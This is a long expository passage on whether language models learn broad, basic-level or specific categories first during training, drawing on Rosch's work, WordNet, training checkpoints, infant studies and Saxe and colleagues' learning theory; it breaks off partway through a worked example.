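# The order in which language models acquire superordinate, basic and subordinate categories during training

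## The three levels of category and what it means to acquire one

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. During training it comes to treat "dalmatian" as the name of a dog and "dog" as the name of an animal, although no part of its training is about categories. Researchers ask whether models first learn to distinguish animals from other things, dogs from other animals, or dalmatians from other dogs. Learning theory mostly predicts that the broadest distinction comes first, whereas children's early words tend to be at the middle level. Evidence from models saved part-way through training is mixed, and no study appears to have measured when a single model learns all three levels, using the same words.

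Psychologists call animal, vehicle and furniture superordinate categories. Dog, car and chair are basic-level categories, the level people normally use to name things. Dalmatian, hatchback and kitchen chair are subordinate categories. The classic account of the three levels is *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which uses twelve experiments to show that the middle level differs in kind from the other two.

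### Why the middle level is special

Attributes come in bundles. A creature with feathers probably has wings, while a creature with fur probably does not. People want each category name to predict as many attributes as possible, which favours narrow categories, but they also want to ignore differences that do not matter, which favours broad ones. Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level balances these aims because it is the broadest level at which members of a category still share many attributes with each other and few with members of other categories.

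They expressed the idea through cue validity. The cue validity of an attribute for a category is the probability that a thing with the attribute belongs to the category. It rises when the attribute is common among members and falls when the attribute is common outside the category. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of the cue validities of its attributes.

Barking is a strong cue to the category dog, because nearly everything that barks is a dog. It is a weak cue to dalmatian, because most things that bark are dogs of other breeds. Spots are a better cue to dalmatian, but dalmatians share their other attributes, such as legs, fur, a tail and a bark, with poodles. The category animal has few cues to add up, because spiders, herring and dogs have so few attributes in common. The total cue strength is therefore highest for dog.

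Rosch and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that, on probability alone, the broadest category would always score highest, since anything that barks is certainly an animal. They therefore stipulated that the cue validity of a whole category is not a true probability, and that it depends on attributes common to the category being available. Their argument depends heavily on that stipulation. Psychologists have since proposed other formulas, such as category utility, which scores a category by how much knowing that a thing belongs to it helps predict the thing's attributes. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2019) cites a comparison in which cue validity, category utility and a third measure led to similar predictions, so the choice of formula may matter less than it seems.

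The experimental support is fairly direct. Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list attributes of objects named at one of the three levels, with 90 seconds per name. They kept an attribute if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. Furniture ended up with no agreed attributes. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7.0, and their subordinates, such as kitchen chair and floor lamp, averaged 7.8. For vehicles, the number rose from 1 at the superordinate level to 11.7 at the basic level and 16.8 at the subordinate level. The increase from basic to subordinate is therefore not always negligible, though here it was about half the increase from superordinate to basic.

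For living things, the students' basic categories were the more general tree, fish and bird, rather than maple, trout and eagle as the experimenters had assumed. Tree had 10 agreed attributes, and kinds of tree such as maple averaged only 11.0. Rosch and colleagues suspected that city dwellers did not know what sets a maple apart. One participant, a former airplane mechanic, could list far more attributes of airplanes than the other students, and had separate routines for working on different types. The basic level thus depends partly on the world and partly on the person categorizing, so a researcher who wants to test a model at that level needs human data on the particular words.

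The attribute study left out "animal" as a superordinate because English speakers often use the word to mean mammal. The evidence for dog comes instead from a study of shape, which also included cats, fish and butterflies. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines of two objects from the same basic category overlapped more than outlines of two objects that shared only a superordinate.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this account to language models. First, a model trained only on text has no direct access to shapes or to the body movements that were also part of the 1976 evidence, so some of the reasons for a human basic level are missing or available to it only through description. Second, Rosch (1978) warned in *Principles of Categorization* that the principles were meant to explain which categories a culture ends up with, not how a child born into that culture acquires them. High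 cue validity is a reason to expect that *dog* might be easy to learn early, but it does not establish the order of learning.

### WordNet and the problem of depth

Testing a model on thousands of words requires a list of which things are kinds of which. Researchers commonly take this list from WordNet, a hand-built database of English. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes its design. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, each standing for one meaning, and connects the noun sets with "is a kind of" links. If English speakers accept the sentence "a dalmatian is a kind of dog", then dalmatian is a hyponym of dog, and dog is a hypernym of dalmatian. The relation is transitive, so animal, a hypernym of dog, is also a hypernym of dalmatian. The chain of links up from a noun seldom has more than a dozen levels.

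The usual measure of distance is path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two meanings. The number of links around a word depends on how finely WordNet's editors divided that part of the vocabulary, so calling everything at one depth superordinate and everything a few links further down basic would not identify the levels correctly.

The running example shows that the number of WordNet links between category levels varies. Documentation for Wn, a software library for reading WordNet, gives dog a minimum depth of 8 and a maximum of 13. The depths differ because dog has two routes to animal. One takes two links, through domestic animal, and the other takes seven, through canine, carnivore, mammal and several more. Chair reaches furniture in two links, through seat. The counts also vary below the basic level. Dalmatian is directly under dog, but collie is under shepherd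 dog, which is under working dog, so collie is at least three links below dog.

In *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, Resnik (1995) objected that links in a taxonomy do not cover equal distances. A single link joins rabbit ears to television antenna, and another joins phytoplankton to living thing. Biological vocabulary can also be much denser than the rest. He instead scored each concept by its information content, the negative logarithm of the probability of meeting an instance of it in text. Similarity scores built on this measure correlated with human judgements at 0.79, against 0.66 for counting links. But information content can only grow or stay level as one moves down a chain from animal to dalmatian, so it has no peak in the middle and cannot mark the basic level either.

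Depth helps identify basic-level concepts within one area of vocabulary but helps little across areas. Hollink and colleagues had two annotators label 518 WordNet concepts as basic or not, in the areas of hand tools, edible fruit and musical instruments, and trained a classifier to reproduce the labels. Depth was its most useful feature. When they trained on two areas and tested on the third, agreement with the human labels fell to between 0.27 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dividing depth and the other structural features by their average within each area raised agreement to 0.74 for tools, but only to 0.37 for music. The annotators themselves disagreed about some fruit, with one choosing berry as basic and the other choosing strawberry and blackberry.

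WordNet does not label the basic level, as Mills notes in *Labeling and Automatically Identifying Basic-Level Categories* (2018). He paid online annotators to label it and gathered 11,221 labels, compared with 152 in the psychological literature. Some of the chains he examined contained no basic-level category. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015), a computer-vision paper, had the same problem with 1,860 WordNet categories. It identified 308 as basic, with some disagreements settled by hand, and these were at different heights in the tree. A study that cuts WordNet at a fixed depth can therefore compare broad categories with narrow ones, but it cannot show much about the basic level unless someone has checked the words.

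### Training steps and checkpoints

Engineers train a language model by next-token prediction. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Each adjustment, computed over a large batch of text, is a training step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step. Researchers can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find the onset time of an ability, which is the step at which a chosen measure counts as having risen under a stated rule.

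Two open families of models let outsiders do this. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. A difference in timing between a small Pythia model and a large one therefore cannot come from the order of the text. Each run lasts 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 300 billion tokens in all. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps.

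The spacing of early checkpoints matters because a good deal happens early in training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia models with nine new random seeds each. Across seeds and sizes, performance on test questions began to improve around step 1,000. No checkpoint exists between steps 512 and 1,000, while the model reads about a billion tokens, so two category levels that both emerged in that interval would look simultaneous. The extra seeds help show whether an order seen in a single run is an accident of its starting weights or of how its text was shuffled.

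OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers larger models and much longer training. *OLMo* (2024) came with its full training text and more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. The OLMo Team (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, added thousands more, for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in the first of its three training stages, about twenty times as many as a Pythia model. The availability of checkpoints from early in training is uneven. A special release of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this release to time onsets. But Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found no released OLMo 3 checkpoints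 near the point where they expected learning to begin.

Researchers also save computation by testing only some of the available checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which skills emerge, samples about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or close to 9,500 Pythia steps. This spacing suits skills that take hundreds of billions of tokens to develop, but it would miss most of how a model learns a common word like "dog".

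### Three senses of "acquired"

Researchers measure at least three different things when they test whether a model has acquired the category "dog", so even perfect checkpoints would not give a single answer about when it did.

One way to test whether a model has acquired a category is to check whether the category can be decoded from its internal activations. As the model reads "the dalmatian slept by the fire", each word produces activations. A researcher can train a probe, a small separate model, to tell from those activations whether the word names an animal or a vehicle, or a dog or a cat. If the probe succeeds on words it was not trained on, and does better than chance and a suitable control, the activations contain the information. This does not show whether the language model uses it.

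Another test is whether the model predicts the right category word. After "a dalmatian is a kind of", "dog" should get a higher probability than "cat", and "animal" a higher probability than "vehicle". Such tests are closer to the training objective, but their results depend on the wording of the prompt and on which words are compared. When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word's probability is the product of the probabilities of the pieces, so a rare word in three pieces may score low for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

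In the most demanding sense, a model has acquired a category when it uses the category's name as people do. Rosch and colleagues showed adults pictures and asked them to write down the name of each object. Of about 1,600 answers, all but 23 were basic-level names and only one was superordinate, even when the superordinate name would have been enough to tell the pictures apart. Word frequency does not explain this, because the superordinate word was more common in written English in nine of the 15 comparisons they could make. A model that assigns "dog" and "animal" sensible probabilities after a leading phrase might still describe a scene using "animal" where a person would use "dog".

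A probe can detect a category at a different point in training than the model's predictions reveal it. Suppose that by an early checkpoint "dalmatian" and "poodle" have both appeared near "fed" and "slept", and "hatchback" near "parked". A probe might already separate animals from vehicles. Yet the model might still complete "a dalmatian is a kind of" with a very common word, since, according to earlier work cited by van der Wal and colleagues, models early in training rely mainly on how common each token is and only gradually take account of context. Later, "dog" might become the top prediction, helped by the phrase "dalmatian dog", while "animal" lags because people seldom write that a dalmatian is an animal. This hypothetical model learned the broad category first according to the probe but the basic level first according to its predictions, so two research teams could report opposite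 orders and both be right.

The date at which a model appears to acquire something can shift by a large factor depending on the measure. In Pythia models, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the probability of correct word forms, such as "books" after "I love", began to rise at or before about 100 million training tokens. The vectors that represent words inside the model began moving toward their final positions only well after a billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion. Abkenar and colleagues interpret this as grammar arriving before meaning. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because a vector can carry usable information about a word while it is still changing, and its distance from its final state is not a test of meaning. Different measures sometimes agree. Van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores on seven language tasks and accuracy on test questions both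 started to climb near step 1,000. None of those tasks concerned levels of category, so researchers have to check case by case how far the three senses of acquisition diverge for dog and animal.

### Four possible orders

Four outcomes are worth telling apart. In the running example they would look like this.

| Order | What successive checkpoints would show |
|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine | The model separates animals from vehicles first, then dogs from cats, then dalmatians from poodles |
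| Basic-first | The model separates dogs from cats before it separates animals from vehicles or dalmatians from poodles |
| All levels together | All three distinctions emerge over the same stretch of training, with no stable sequence |
| Specific items before categories | The model learns what goes with the word "dalmatian", such as spots, before it groups dalmatians with other dogs or dogs with other animals |

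Many experiments cover only two levels, so their results can fit more than one order of acquisition. If a model separates dogs from cats before it separates dalmatians from poodles, the result fits both the coarse-to-fine and the basic-first order, which differ only in whether animal is acquired before dog. Comparing animal with dog distinguishes those two orders. But if the model acquires dog first, the result fits both the basic-first order and learning that starts with specific items and moves to broader categories.

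Widely spaced checkpoints would make all levels appear to emerge together, whatever order the model acquired them in. A finding that they emerge together is therefore informative only if the gaps between checkpoints are short compared with the time each distinction takes to form.

The last row of the table raises a problem specific to text, because "dalmatian" is a word as well as a category. A model may learn that "spotted" often precedes "dalmatian" as it learns any other word pairing, which is only knowledge about the word. To count as having the subordinate category, the model would have to apply that knowledge to new cases, for instance by treating a particular dog as spotted after reading only that it is a dalmatian.

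## What infants and children learn first

Psychologists find different orders of acquisition depending on the task they give. When children sort pictures or name things, they tend to succeed at the basic level first. But babies who cannot yet talk, and toddlers handling toys, often distinguish animals from furniture or vehicles before they distinguish one kind of animal from another. Researchers have disagreed about whether these results conflict or the tasks measure different things.

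### Sorting pictures

Rosch and colleagues showed young children sets of three photographs and asked them to point to the two that were the same kind of thing. Some children saw sets such as two cats and a car, in which the matching pair came from one basic category. Others saw sets such as a cat, a dog and a car, in which the matching pair was the two animals. Three-year-olds chose correctly 99% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Four-year-olds scored 100% in the first group and 96% in the second.

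Knowing the names does not seem to explain this success. The three-year-olds paired the basic-level pictures almost perfectly but gave the right name for only 65% of the pairs they had to explain.

Older children had the harder task of sorting 16 pictures into groups. In kindergarten and first grade, 14 of 16 children succeeded when the pictures fell into basic categories, such as four shoes, four chairs, four cars and four men's faces. Only 8 of 16 succeeded with superordinate categories, where they had to put a shoe with a sock, a shirt and a pair of pants. With so few children, this difference is borderline statistically significant. By third grade, every child could sort both ways.

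In both experiments, children could succeed by using broad categories alone. The odd picture always came from the other superordinate category, so a child who could tell animals from vehicles could pair two cats and leave out a car without being able to tell a cat from a dog. The shoes, chairs, cars and faces in the sorting task also came from four different broad categories. The results show that children find it easier to group two cats than to group a cat with a fish, but not that they can tell dogs from cats before they can tell animals from vehicles.

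The three-year-olds' near-perfect scores also meant that Rosch and colleagues could not test whether the subordinate level comes later. Mervis and Crisafi (1982), in *Order of Acquisition of Subordinate-, Basic-, and Superordinate-Level Categories*, tested all three levels with made-up items, so the children could not rely on names they already knew. Children aged two and a half, four, and five and a half had to choose which of two items was the same kind of thing as a third. This ability appeared first at the basic level, then at the superordinate level and last at the subordinate level.

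Mervis and Crisafi suspected that children first learn the level at which categories are most clearly differentiated from their neighbours, which Rosch and colleagues had identified as the basic level. They asked adults to judge how similar pairs of items were, using the same items and others from two natural hierarchies. The more differentiated a level was, the earlier children had mastered it. The match is suggestive, but three levels can be ranked in only six ways, so it could be due to chance. The judgements also came from adults, because the task was too complex for children.

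### First words

Early speech favours the basic level even more strongly. Rosch and colleagues studied transcripts of a girl known as Sarah, whom the psychologist Roger Brown's team recorded for two hours a week. In the earliest stage of her speech, nearly all her names for fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles and musical instruments were basic-level. Rosch and colleagues also had 30 three-year-olds name nine pictures each, and 269 of the 270 names were basic-level. Even the wrong names were usually basic-level, as when children called grapes blueberries. Jeremy Anglin's studies of early word meanings in the 1970s found a similar pattern, in which children tended to learn "dog" before both "animal" and "collie".

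A child's first use of a word does not show how broad a category the child attaches to it. Some young children call every medium-sized animal a dog. They have learned a basic-level word but may be using it for something closer to the category animal. Other children use a word too narrowly, accepting that a baseball is a ball but not that a football is. Sarah's vocabulary is therefore good evidence of which words children say first, but much weaker evidence of which categories they form first.

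Tests that depend on words also start too late to show how categories begin. The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler made this objection to much of the early evidence for the basic level. To find out what children distinguish before they can talk, researchers have to rely on where the children look and what they touch.

### What babies look at

Babies tend to look longer at something new, and psychologists use this habit to study how babies categorize. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) describe the standard procedure. An experimenter shows a baby several members of one category, such as photographs of different cats, and then shows a new cat beside a member of another category, such as a dog. Both pictures are new, so a baby who has only memorized the earlier photographs has no reason to prefer either. If the baby looks longer at the dog, the experimenter concludes that the baby has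 formed a category that includes the new cat and excludes the dog.

Babies of three to four months pass this test when they first see cats but fail it when they first see dogs. According to *Asymmetric interference in 3 to 4 month olds sequential category learning*, the category they form from dogs does not exclude cats. The result depends on how similar and how varied the photographs are. It need not reflect prior knowledge of cats or dogs, since babies may form the category during the experiment.

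Babies of the same age can form broad categories as well. In experiments by Behl-Chadha, three- to four-month-olds who had seen cats, elephants, zebras and other mammals treated a deer as familiar but treated birds, fish and furniture as new. They could also separate chairs from couches, beds and tables. If babies can form categories at both levels at this age, we cannot tell from age alone which level came first.

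Quinn and Johnson (1996), in *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations During Early Development*, used a simulation to investigate the order in which categories are learned. They measured 13 attributes of the photographs used with babies, such as leg length, tail length and the distance between the eyes, and trained a small neural network on the measurements. The 24 training pictures showed cats, dogs, elephants, rabbits, chairs, tables, beds and dressers. For each picture, the network had to switch on one output for the basic category and another for either mammal or furniture.

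The network separated mammals from furniture after 120 presentations, or about five for each picture. It recognized elephants at 960 presentations, most of the other basic categories by 3,600 and chairs only at 7,200. Activity in the three units of its middle layer followed the same order, separating mammals from furniture at 480 presentations but not cats from dogs.

This result may simply reflect the number of examples, since half of the pictures were mammals but only an eighth were cats, giving the network four times as many examples of the broad label. Quinn and Johnson also ran a version without the two broad labels, in which the network had to learn only narrow ones such as cat, dog and chair. By 480 presentations, one middle unit had an average activity between 0.08 and 0.21 for the four mammals and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the four kinds of furniture. The network had formed the broad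 distinction while learning the narrow ones, without being trained to do so.

Even without information about faces and tails, which furniture lacks, the network learned the broad distinction before any basic category. Its only inputs were the number and length of the legs and the height and width of the object, and with these it never learned to tell cats from dogs.

In another version, which is especially relevant to language models, Quinn and Johnson replaced the categories mammal and furniture with two arbitrary groups, one containing cats, elephants, chairs and beds, and the other containing dogs, rabbits, tables and dressers. The network learned these groups and the basic categories in no clear order. Even so, at 480 presentations its middle units separated mammals from furniture. This was the first category distinction the network formed, but someone who looked only at the outputs would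 have missed it because none of them expressed it.

These simulations show that a coarse-to-fine order can arise from the similarities among pictures alone, but not that babies follow it. In a later study, published in 2000, the same two researchers found that two-month-olds distinguished mammals from furniture, but found no sign that they distinguished cats from other mammals. This fits the simulations, but two-month-olds' poor vision could also explain it, because blur hides the difference between a cat and a rabbit more than the difference between a cat and a dresser.

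### What toddlers touch

Mandler and her colleagues tested older children with toys. The experimenter puts a mixed set in front of the child, typically four toys from each of two categories, such as animals and vehicles, and does not ask the child to sort them. Children often touch several similar objects in a row. If a child touches animals in longer runs than chance would produce, and does the same with vehicles, the experimenter concludes that the child is sensitive to the distinction.

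This method can avoid the weakness in the sorting experiments because both categories can be kinds of animal. Mandler, Patricia Bauer and Laraine McDonough reported in 1991 that 18-month-olds responded to the difference between animals and vehicles, but not reliably to differences between similar animals. The ability to tell similar animals apart developed over the following year. Broad distinctions came first, the opposite of what the picture-sorting results seemed to suggest.

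Mandler and McDonough found something similar with babies under a year old. They gave each baby several toys from one category, one at a time, then a toy from another category, and measured whether the baby spent longer examining the new toy. Babies distinguished toy birds from toy airplanes even though both had outstretched wings. Mandler argued that they were responding to what kind of thing each toy was, not just to how it looked. On her account, babies notice early that some things start moving by themselves and that these things tend to have faces and limbs, which lets them recognize a motionless toy as an animal.

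David Rakison and George Butterworth proposed a simpler explanation. Animals have legs and vehicles have wheels, so a child who notices only those parts will touch toys of the same kind in a row, just as a child who understands what animals are would. To tell the two explanations apart, they made hybrids, such as cows with wheels and trucks with animal legs. Children around the start of their second year tended to treat the wheeled cows like vehicles and the trucks with legs like animals. When the animals and vehicles did not differ in these parts, the children did not separate them.

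Sabina Pauen's experiments with 11-month-olds provide the best evidence that infants can tell animals from furniture without relying on any single part. She used toy animals and toy furniture made to look alike, with similar legs and textures. Even the animals' eyes were physically the same as the knobs on the furniture. The babies still told the two groups apart, just as well as other babies did with realistic toys.

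The two sets of experiments are compatible. Rakison and Butterworth set a conspicuous part against everything else about the object, and the babies relied on the part. Pauen removed the conspicuous difference, and the babies used what was left. Babies may rely heavily on legs and wheels when they can, while also knowing other things about animals. The broad-first result still describes which distinctions babies make, but it is weaker evidence about their concepts, since a child who separates legs from wheels has not necessarily grasped what animals have in common.

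### What parents call things

Unlike looking and touching, naming depends on the names a child has heard. In his 1958 essay "How Shall a Thing Be Called?", Roger Brown pointed out that adults tell a child that a dime is a dime, although it is also money, a metal object and a coin from a particular year. He argued that adults choose the name that groups things in the way most useful to the child, who has to treat all dimes alike when buying something and can ignore the dates. If so, the order of children's first words may largely reflect adults' choices.

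The word counts that led Rosch and colleagues to reject frequency as an explanation came from written documents, which are a poor guide to what a two-year-old hears. The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland instead counted words that the mothers of Sarah and another child, Adam, used when talking to them. In every area they examined, the mothers used the most frequent basic-level names more often than the general one. Adam's mother seldom or never used the general names other than "animal". She used only three of 40 specific names for birds, fish, trees and flowers.

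The frequency explanation is partly compatible with Rosch's. Adults prefer basic-level names even when talking to each other, so the structure of the categories may shape what parents say, which in turn shapes what children learn to say. Rosch and colleagues made this point in a parenthesis about Sarah.

Some languages have few settled words above or below the basic level. Rosch and colleagues asked four fluent signers of American Sign Language about categories of objects other than plants and animals. They found consistent signs for 90% of the basic-level categories, 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates. Even children who can distinguish such categories cannot learn names for them that people around them do not use.

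Maureen Callanan's studies in the 1980s found that parents often introduced a superordinate word by relating it to basic-level words the child already knew, for example by saying that a car is a kind of vehicle. Such a sentence states the hypernym relation explicitly. The broader word therefore comes later partly because parents use the narrower one to explain it.

Thibaut and Witt (2023) describe a basic-level bias, a proposed tendency for children to name a new object at the basic level without prompting. *Children's hypotheses about word meanings* casts doubt on the stronger idea that children assume any new word is a basic-level name. Children who heard an unfamiliar word such as "quadruped" tended to give it a basic-level meaning only if they already knew a basic-level name for the thing. They seemed to be translating the new word into a familiar one. The preference disappeared for items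 they could not name at any level, such as a manta ray. It was still absent when the experimenters used one-syllable nonsense words to check whether the length of the original words had been the problem.

### How both orders can be right

Rogers and McClelland argued in 2004 that children's categories develop from broad to narrow while their naming starts in the middle, and that a single learning process can produce both. They demonstrated this with a neural network that learned facts about 21 plants and animals. Given a thing and a type of question, the network had to produce the right answers, such as that a robin has wings or that it can fly. In response to separate questions, it had to give the thing's general, basic and specific names, such as "animal", "bird" and "robin" for the robin.

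In the main simulation, each basic name was the right answer three times as often as each general or specific name, roughly matching the counts from mothers' speech. As training went on, Rogers and McClelland examined how similar the network's internal patterns for different things were and which name it produced. They counted the most specific name whose output exceeded a fixed threshold as the name produced.

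| Rounds of training | Internal patterns | Names produced |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Not reported | None above the threshold |
| 400 | Plants separate from animals, with finer distinctions still confused | Not reported |
| 2,000 | Not reported | "Tree", "flower", "bird" and "fish" |
| 6,000 | Correctly arranged at all levels | Mostly specific names, such as "robin" |
| 8,000 | Not reported | Specific names for everything that had one |

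The network's internal patterns developed from coarse to fine, but it used basic-level names first and never went through a stage of calling things "animal" or "plant". The rule for choosing a name favours narrower names over broader ones, but that did not cause this result. The average output for the correct basic name was also generally stronger than those for the superordinate and subordinate names throughout training.

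Frequency accounts for much of the basic level's advantage. When Rogers and McClelland made all names equally common, the basic level kept only a slight lead, which became negligible after about 2,000 rounds of training. Even then, the network was trained more often on an individual thing's specific name than on its general one. "Animal" applies to 13 things in the simulation and "robin" to one, so the network was trained to call the robin a robin about 13 times as often as to call it an animal.

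The rest of the advantage comes from applying what is learned about one thing to similar things. When the network learns to call a robin a bird, what it learns carries over to the canary, because the two have similar internal patterns. This helps it learn names that similar things share, such as "bird", but hinders it in learning names that differ between them, such as "robin" and "canary". Basic-level names benefit most when members of a category have a lot in common with each other and little in common with neighbouring categories.

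Rogers and McClelland tested the explanation by changing the properties of the plants and animals while keeping all names equally common. When birds resembled other birds but were no more like fish than like trees, the network learned basic names fastest. When all animals were alike apart from their names, it learned general names fastest. When properties were assigned at random, it learned specific names first. The order of naming thus depended on the properties of the plants and animals and was not built into the network.

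The same mechanism explains some exceptions. When the names were equally common, the network learned "penguin" before it learned to call the penguin a bird, but it learned to call the sparrow a bird before it learned "sparrow". Penguins swim and do not fly, so what the network had learned about other birds helped it less with penguins. Children may also learn "penguin" before they use "bird" for penguins. The results of an experiment on naming order can therefore depend on whether it uses typical members of each category.

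The simulations show that a network can learn broad categories first and still learn basic-level names first, so the infant studies and the early-speech studies do not contradict each other. This does not establish that children learn this way, since Rogers and McClelland chose the properties and frequencies by hand and acknowledged that they had not captured a child's real experience. The dogs and cats in their network also had no specific names, such as dalmatian.

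### The equivalent tests for a language model

Tests of what infants look at or touch resemble decoding categories from a model's activations, because both measure whether the learner distinguishes two categories without requiring it to name either. Naming tests resemble word prediction, because both depend on which of several correct words the learner produces. Picture sorting falls between these two kinds of test, and could correspond to comparing a model's activations for three words or to asking the model which two belong together.

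| Task for children | Evidence of a category | Closest test of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | The child looks longer at a picture from a new category | A probe separates the categories using the model's activations |
| Touching toys | The child touches members of one category in a row | Words from one category have similar activations, without any training on labels |
| Sorting pictures | The child pairs two things of the same kind | Two of three words have the most similar activations, or the model selects them when asked |
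| Naming | The child says "dog" instead of "animal" or "dalmatian" | The model gives "dog" a higher probability than the other two names |

Looking-time studies of infants resemble probing a language model in that some of the learning happens during the experiment. A baby sees a series of cats before the test, and a probe is trained on examples before its test. But the probe usually receives labelled examples of both categories, often in large numbers, while the baby sees a few unlabelled pictures of one.

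Tests of language models can have the same flaws as the child experiments. Suppose a test gives a model credit for ranking "dog" above "hatchback" after "a dalmatian is a kind of". The model can pass if it has learned only that a dalmatian is an animal, which is the same problem as with the two cats and the car. The alternative has to be another animal, such as "cat". A probe that separates animals from vehicles may likewise depend on one strong cue, such as whether a word tends to appear near "drove", much as children relied on wheels. Pauen's approach suggests choosing words that do not differ on the obvious cue and checking whether the probe still separates the two categories.

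The comparison between children and language models is weakest for naming. A language model learns mostly from text that adults wrote for other readers, not from parents talking about what is in front of a child. In written English, superordinate names are often more common than basic-level ones. If Rogers and McClelland are right that frequency is important, a model's predictions may favour the basic level less than a child's early speech does, or not at all for some words.

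Babies also spend months looking at animals before they learn to name them, whereas a language model learns about dogs and about the word "dog" from the same text. The model may still learn to distinguish categories in a different order from the one in which it learns their names. Rogers and McClelland's network practised names and properties together from the start, yet it separated animals from plants internally before it produced its first basic-level names.

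## Theory of learning from nested properties

Rogers and McClelland's network separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish. A simulation alone cannot explain why, or show whether the order would hold if the network were trained on different facts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, addressed both questions using a simpler network whose learning they could describe exactly. Their result is the main theoretical reason to expect a coarse-to-fine order, and it also shows what would have to be true for the basic level to come first.

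### Things in, properties out

The network receives the identity of a thing and has to produce the thing's properties. Given a canary, for example, it should switch on "can move" and "can fly". Each thing has its own input unit, so the network starts with no information that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. A language model similarly starts with an unrelated random vector for each token in its vocabulary.

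Two layers of weights connect the input to the output. The first turns the input into a pattern of activity in a hidden layer, and the second turns that pattern into predicted properties. Both layers are linear, so they only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. After each example, gradient descent changes both sets of weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true properties.

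A table can show what the network has to learn, with a column for each thing and a row for each property. An entry is 1 if the thing has the property and 0 otherwise. Saxe and colleagues used a table with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each thing also has one property of its own.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks such a table into a sum of simpler patterns, or modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across things with a pattern across properties. One mode treats all four things alike. Another separates the canary and salmon from the oak and rose, and separates moving from having roots. Two finer modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Each mode's strength, its singular value *s*, measures how much of the table it accounts for. The squared strengths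 of the shared mode, the animal–plant mode and each finer mode are in the ratio 7 to 3 to 1.

### Why the strongest patterns come first

Saxe and colleagues showed that if the weights start small and learning is gradual, the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. Let *a* be the strength of a mode in the network's current predictions. It starts at a tiny value *a*₀ and grows towards *s* at the rate

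d*a*/d*t* = (2/τ) · *a* · (*s* − *a*)

where *t* is training time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The term *s* − *a* is the error that remains. The term *a* is there because the correction to each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, so while both are small neither changes much. Solving the equation gives the growth curve:

*a*(*t*) = *s* · exp(2*st*/τ) / (exp(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

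The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat start, a rapid rise and a levelling off at *s*. To find when the mode is half learned, set *a*(*t*) to *s*/2. This gives exp(2*st*/τ) = *s*/*a*₀ − 1, and therefore

half-way time = (τ/2*s*) · ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the *s* in the denominator matters most. If one mode is twice as strong as another and both start from the same tiny value, the network reaches the half-way point of the stronger mode in little more than half the time it needs for the weaker one.

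This result requires depth. A network with one layer of weights can represent the same predictions, but its equation lacks the term *a*, so when it starts from zero it reaches the half-way point of every mode at about 0.69τ, whatever the mode's strength.

The theory also requires data in which broad distinctions are stronger than narrow ones. Saxe and colleagues generated such data by starting each property at the top of a family tree and passing it down, with a small chance of its value flipping on each branch. Broader splits in the tree always had larger singular values. If every branch divides into the same number of smaller ones, the time needed to learn a level grows exponentially with its depth.

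The theory also predicts characteristic mistakes. When the network has learned the animal–plant mode but not yet the difference between birds and fish, it partly predicts that the salmon can fly, because one of the two animals flies. The error shrinks as the network learns the finer mode. A single-layer network never goes through this phase. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same equations to the effect of individual training examples. The influence of an example that shares only the category animal, such as a sparrow, reaches its turning point before that of an example that shares the narrower category mammal, such as a cat.

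### Eight things at three levels

Rosch and colleagues found most attributes at the basic level and hardly any at the superordinate level, so the basic level might be expected to come first. The example below tests this with Saxe and colleagues' formulas, but is not from their paper.

In this example, eight subordinate items belong to four basic categories: dalmatian and poodle (dogs), salmon and cod (fish), hatchback and convertible (cars), and canoe and ferry (boats). Dogs and fish are animals, and cars and boats are vehicles. Each superordinate category has *b* properties shared by all its members, each basic category has *m* further properties, and each item has *n* of its own.

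The strength of a split depends on how many properties things have in common. Saxe and colleagues showed that in a regular tree its square equals an item's total overlap with its own category, including itself, minus its total overlap with one neighbouring category at the same level. For the eight items this gives:

- 4*b* + 2*m* + *n* for the split between animals and vehicles
- 2*m* + *n* for the splits between dogs and fish and between cars and boats
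- *n* for the splits within each basic category, such as dalmatian and poodle

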